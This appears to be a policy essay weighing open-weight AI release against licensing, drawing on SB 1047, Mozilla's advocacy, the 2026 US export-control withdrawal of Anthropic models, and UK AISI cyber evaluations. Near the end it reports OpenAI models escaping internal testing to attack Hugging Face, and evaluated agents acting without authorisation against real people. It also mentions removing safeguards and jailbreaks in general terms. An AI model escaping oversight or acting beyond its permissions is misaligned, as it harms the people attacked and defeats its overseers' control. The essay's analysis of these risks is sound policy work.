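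Most of the dominant companies did not act as if SB 1047 would protect them. That counts against the second premise as applied to this bill, but not as applied to licensing in general, since OpenAI could oppose a state law and still want a federal one that suited it better.

In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats objected that only a few firms would have to comply with the bill, and that those firms might influence the regulator to protect their own power. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic proposed amendments and legislators adopted many of them. Those changes dropped a planned regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. They reduced the burden on every large lab but created no barriers for newcomers.

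Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) mentioned the danger to innovation, but his main objection, almost the reverse of Mozilla's, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention open source or market concentration. Because of the veto, nobody found out whether the bill would have discouraged open release. California returned to the subject a year later with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

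### Who else fears concentrated power

Howard took the third premise furthest in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if AI does become powerful enough to threaten catastrophe, rules that control the models themselves could create an imbalance of power so severe that it destroys society. His argument does not depend on the risk being speculative, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more it matters who controls it.

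Many people who worry about catastrophe agree that concentrated power is dangerous. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a declaration warning that the race to replace humans with AI is concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises a similar concern about the state, arguing that Congress may need a stronger check on how the executive uses AI. One corrupt official can do limited damage, but AI systems could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, acting together and hiding the evidence.

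The Future of Life Institute disagrees with Surman mainly about the remedy. It has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A ban that applies to everyone would not give a few companies control of the systems it covers, though today's leading companies would keep their lead in everything else. Surman would rather make the technology widely available, but he is not committed to releasing everything. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, he presented a framework that treats openness as a matter of degree and does not prescribe one correct level for every system.

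Open release also leaves much of the power with rich developers. Anyone can download an open model, but running it for many users takes expensive chips, and training the next one takes a data centre. A small company that builds on an open-weight model still depends on a rich developer to keep releasing new ones. Surman's answer is what he calls public AI, shared computing and other resources that governments pay for as they do highways. He told Hendrix that the idea gets too little attention. SB 1047 included a first step in this direction, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Mozilla praised that part of the bill, but the plan depended on legislators finding the money later.

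So far, closed companies have not shut out open-weight models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on one widely used index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed ones. But of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked, none included the training-data information that a full open-source definition requires, so outsiders still can't rebuild any of them from scratch.

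Both sides have commercial interests, but that does not make Surman wrong about licensing or Altman wrong about danger. Surman told Hendrix that OpenAI may have closed its models partly for safety, but that "a lot of it, I think, is for commercial gain". A company can profit from secrecy and still believe its own warnings. Mozilla invests in open-source AI and gets most of its revenue from Google, which also opposed SB 1047. *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026) describes Mozilla's September 2026 agreement to offer one of Mistral's models in Firefox's new AI panel, so limits on open weights could now hurt one of Mozilla's own products.

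### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported. The order, which also covered foreigners inside the United States, was much closer to licensing than anything in SB 1047. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

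The government cited national security, as officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026).

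Critics argued about whether this amounted to licensing. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models. Just Security noted that the order expressly did not create a licensing system, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one without a legal basis. But the Commerce Department had used export controls, which did not depend on the new order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion.

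Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. The article agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

Surman cited the episode in an article for Fortune on 29 June, while the controls were still in force (Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*). He wrote that the suspension had unnerved governments and companies around the world by showing that one government could "unilaterally cut off technology used by others". He proposed a coalition of middle powers, such as Canada and the members of the European Union, that would build on open-source AI. In November 2025 he had already told Axios that real policy impact on AI would come from governments' concern with technological sovereignty.

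The withdrawal fits the first premise only loosely, because access was restricted for fear of misuse by hostile states, not extinction. It fits the second premise badly, because the restrictions fell on two leading closed companies, which licensing is supposed to protect. RANE thought that Chinese rivals might gain most. A lasting system of government approval could still eventually favour established firms, since they have the lawyers and the contacts in Washington. AEI warned that a licensing regime could become a "competitive moat" around them. A few weeks in June are not enough to show whether that will happen.

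The third premise is the best supported, but in a different form from the one Surman gave the Senate. His gatekeepers in 2023 were companies, whereas the gatekeeper in June 2026 was a government, which could switch off a service around the world because every customer reached the models through one company. It could not have done this to weights that people had already downloaded. That gives other countries a stronger reason to want open models than anything in the argument about licensing, but it also means that nobody could take back an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous.

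## Are the risks speculative, and does open release make them worse?

Releasing weights is irreversible, so it matters a great deal whether the dangers are real. In "A Third Way on AI", Surman and François called the fears behind proposals to shut down open-source AI "speculative", and added that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". Either claim, if true, would remove most of the case for keeping weights secret, because there is nothing to prevent if a danger isn't real, and secrecy doesn't help if closed models are equally dangerous. Researchers who want some models to stay closed therefore have to answer both.

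### What "speculative" has to mean

A risk can be called speculative because the event has never happened, because it is unlikely, or because nobody has good evidence about it. Anyone assessing the risk of human extinction will find that it has never happened, so the lack of a precedent can't settle how seriously to take it. Engineers already prepare for unprecedented events when they build dams to survive floods larger than any on record.

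Low probability would be a better reason to dismiss a fear, but Surman and François gave no estimate. In July 2024 Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing extinction-level harm. He was answering people who compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward or punishment justifies belief in God however unlikely it is that God exists. Bengio replied that 5 per cent is not a tiny probability. But he trusted the survey only about as much as economists' long-term forecasts, and said that such polls are not enough to drive policy alone.

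The third meaning fits Surman's words best. He and François described longer-term risks as "still emerging and being explored", and they wanted the Commerce Department to gather evidence before anyone restricted open models. Even if those risks are real, his argument requires only that nobody has good evidence that publishing weights adds much to them.

That position is more defensible, but evidence may turn up that undermines it. It also depends on who has the burden of proof. Surman would let developers publish until someone shows that a release is dangerous. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high. He adds that laws and treaties take years to establish, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

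The two sides disagreed less about the models of the time than their tone suggests. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that existing AI arguably lacked the abilities needed for the most extreme risks. They themselves called one danger "more speculative", that of a model evading monitoring, acquiring money and computing power, or copying its own weights elsewhere. In 2024 Bengio still thought open release plausibly did more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study real systems. Both expected this to change as models improved and wanted rules in place before then.

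### The analogy with software security

Surman and François's appeal to "internet history" drew on decades of experience with open-source software, including Firefox. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program. A researcher spots a flaw, the maintainers write a fix, and users install the update. Attackers can then no longer use the flaw against those users. Keeping the code secret gives weaker protection than it seems to, because attackers can often find flaws without seeing the code.

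The essay notes that open source has already caught critical bugs in the tools people use to develop AI. Those tools are ordinary software, so the usual argument for open source applies to them. It applies less well to a trained model, because weights contain no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. Seger and colleagues point out that finding safety problems in a model takes a lot of time and money, and fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply.

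A more important difference is that someone running a web browser is a potential victim and has good reason to install the update, but someone using an AI model to plan an attack will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues make this point about malicious users, and add that a developer can't ensure that well-meaning users will update their copies either.

Releasing weights also removes most of the protection around a model. The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those filters. With enough skill and computing power, they can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or train in new dangerous abilities. Safety testing before release is therefore less informative for an open model than for a closed one, because people will also use modified versions that the developer didn't test.

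Bengio addresses the claim about equal abuse. He grants that people can abuse closed models too, for example with jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. But he says that attacks are much easier to find on an open system, and that the developer can't repair it after release. Both kinds of technology can be open to abuse without being "just as likely" to suffer it. Neither essay includes a count of cases, so both rely on argument to compare the likelihoods.

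Some people argue that open release will protect everyone because, if everybody has a powerful AI, the good ones will outnumber the bad ones and win. Bengio answers that a majority doesn't help if attacking is easier than defending. The attacker chooses the time and method, and may do immense damage before the defenders find a countermeasure.

The argument from public scrutiny holds up better for present harms. A hospital that learns its model is biased wants to correct it or stop using it, and outside researchers can check a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. Seger and colleagues accept that outside evaluation is valuable but think there are safer ways to get it, such as releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors special access. If the company decides who gets that access, though, it becomes the gatekeeper Surman warned the Senate about. Seger and colleagues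 would have governments oversee these decisions, possibly through licensing, which Surman also opposes.

Bengio takes the worry about gatekeepers seriously. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that open weights help share power and that his own research group uses them. But he expects training costs to leave much of the power with a few organisations, and he would rather force those organisations to include outsiders in their governance and accept more public scrutiny.

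Surman can reply that restrictions are also hard to undo. A legislature can repeal a law, but the small developers it drove out of business may not return. This is a fair reason to be careful about broad restrictions. It is less persuasive as an argument against delaying the release of one unusually dangerous model, since the developer can still publish the weights a year later.

### Counting only the added risk

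Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Suppose attackers use a new open-weight model in 40 successful attacks in a year, and 35 of those attacks would have succeeded anyway with a search engine or a jailbroken closed model. The marginal risk is the other 5 attacks.

The open model's marginal risk depends heavily on the 35 attacks that would have succeeded without it. If closed developers improve their safeguards and that number falls to 10, the marginal risk rises to 30 attacks a year, even though the open model hasn't changed. The order of releases also matters, because once an open model is public, a regulator counts it as an existing tool when judging the next one. If ten models in a row each add 5 attacks a year, each release looks minor, but together they add 50 attacks a year.

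Mozilla pushed for this way of judging open models. In March 2024 it and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a letter from nearly 50 signatories to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories asked her department to look at marginal risk, and cited researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had stressed how little evidence there was that open models create new risks. But this lack of evidence does not show that the added risk is small, because few people may have run the right tests.

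The signatories also wanted policy to focus on how people use AI rather than on the models themselves. That works for a bank or a landlord, whose use of AI a regulator can inspect, but not for a criminal who runs a downloaded model on private machines without telling the regulator.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the study, published its report on 30 July 2024. NTIA focused on policies for open-weight models rather than measures against AI risks in general. According to Public Knowledge, the report found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open weights. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) said the recommendations supported making the key components of powerful models widely available.

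This was close to what Mozilla had asked for, but the approval was provisional. FedScoop reported that NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, including through compulsory audits if appropriate, and to develop benchmarks that could trigger action, which might eventually include restricting access to models. NTIA thus treated the danger as speculative in the third sense and proposed a way to detect when it no longer was.

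### The evidence at the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the institute Britain launched at Bletchley, tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. Its hardest test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing the network and, unlike in its earlier tests, left no deliberate weakness for a model to find. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two closed OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help.

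*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

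A real company would usually be harder to attack in some respects. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. The network had automated protection, but nobody was defending it. A mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use.

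The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards. That makes the result less alarming for a closed model, because OpenAI's customers get the version with safeguards on. It would offer little reassurance about an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its safeguards too.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation, because its measurement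 doesn't show whether open models can reproduce the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

A later result suggests that open-weight models can reproduce some of the cyber capabilities of closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older UK AISI test, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 completed the same test once in ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

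Kimi K3 was still well behind. It reached step 17 on average, compared with between 28 and 29 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about 20.

This is good news for Mozilla, whose survey of open-source AI found a similar gap. A short gap means a small company can use nearly the best AI on its own machines. It also means people defending computer networks have little time to prepare before the same abilities are available without safeguards. Surman's side can't easily argue both that open models have almost caught up and that fears about what they can do are speculative.

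Closed models have not been safe either, which supports the other half of his argument. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's own closed model. AISI has published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. Open release adds less risk the more often the safeguards on closed models fail.

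But these cases can't show that the two kinds of model are equally prone to abuse. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers' requests went through its service. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, there might have been no report, so counts of known incidents probably understate the misuse of open models.

Keeping weights secret also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models, which had escaped from internal testing, had carried it out, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*. AISI had a similar incident, in which agents it was evaluating took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These incidents support the position of Surman and the other signatories of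 the Joint Statement, who had rejected the idea that proprietary control alone could protect society.

They also make "speculative" a poor description of some of the risks. AI systems have broken into real networks without instructions to do so, and in tests they have taken over networks that experts had tried to secure. Nobody can now say that serious cyber misuse or a limited loss of control has never happened or lacks evidence. The claim that AI will cause human extinction still rests on inference from current systems to much more capable ones. Cyber tests also don't show what a model could do with biology or other dangerous subjects. The results give researchers a reason to raise their probability estimates but don't provide a way to calculate a probability.

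The United States has not yet restricted open weights in response to the evidence. On 24 July, the day after the Kimi K3 assessment came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter in which 35 companies warned the US government against over-restricting open models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*, Mozilla also signed, alongside companies it often disagrees with, such as Palantir and Microsoft. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

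### Surman's constructive answer

Since Bletchley, Surman has spent some of his time on the "responsible release" that he and François called for. In 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts for the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. The aim was to work out what "open" should mean for large AI models, which the old software definitions don't fit.

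The work led to "Unpacking Open Source AI", a paper in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* that Surman co-wrote with many others. When Mozilla announced the paper in August 2026, he explained that it separates an AI system into parts such as data, code, weights and documentation, and considers how open each one is. A developer might publish the weights but not the training data, or the code but little about how it tested the model.

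This answers the complaint that defenders of open source treat openness as all or nothing. It also brings Surman's position closer to that of Seger and colleagues, who in 2023 asked developers and open-source communities to agree on detailed standards for when to release each component. But the framework provides a vocabulary, not those standards, so it doesn't specify which models, if any, are too dangerous to publish.

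The paper's other main idea is that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its safeguards, moderation and the people responsible for it. This is a sensible way to judge a company's chatbot, because the same model can be safe in one product and harmful in another. But whoever downloads an open-weight model builds the system around it, and a malicious user will leave the safeguards out. The idea therefore helps regulators deal with careless companies more than with deliberate attackers.

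ROOST, the nonprofit for open safety tools that began at the Paris summit, has the same strength and limit. Surman sits on its board, according to Mozilla. He told The Innovator that it would start with "obvious near-term risks" and compared it to the foundations that support the open-source projects Linux and Apache. Free tools help startups that want to protect their users but can't afford to build their own. They address one of the dangers the Joint Statement acknowledged, that ill-equipped developers might deploy open models badly, but do nothing about people who want to cause harm.

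A safeguard against that person would have to be part of the weights. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and was selective in what it removed, but that further training might undo it. If researchers could make such a safeguard last, developers could publish more capable models with less risk. Until then, developers of the most dangerous models face the choice that Surman's framework leaves open, and they can't reverse a decision to publish the weights.
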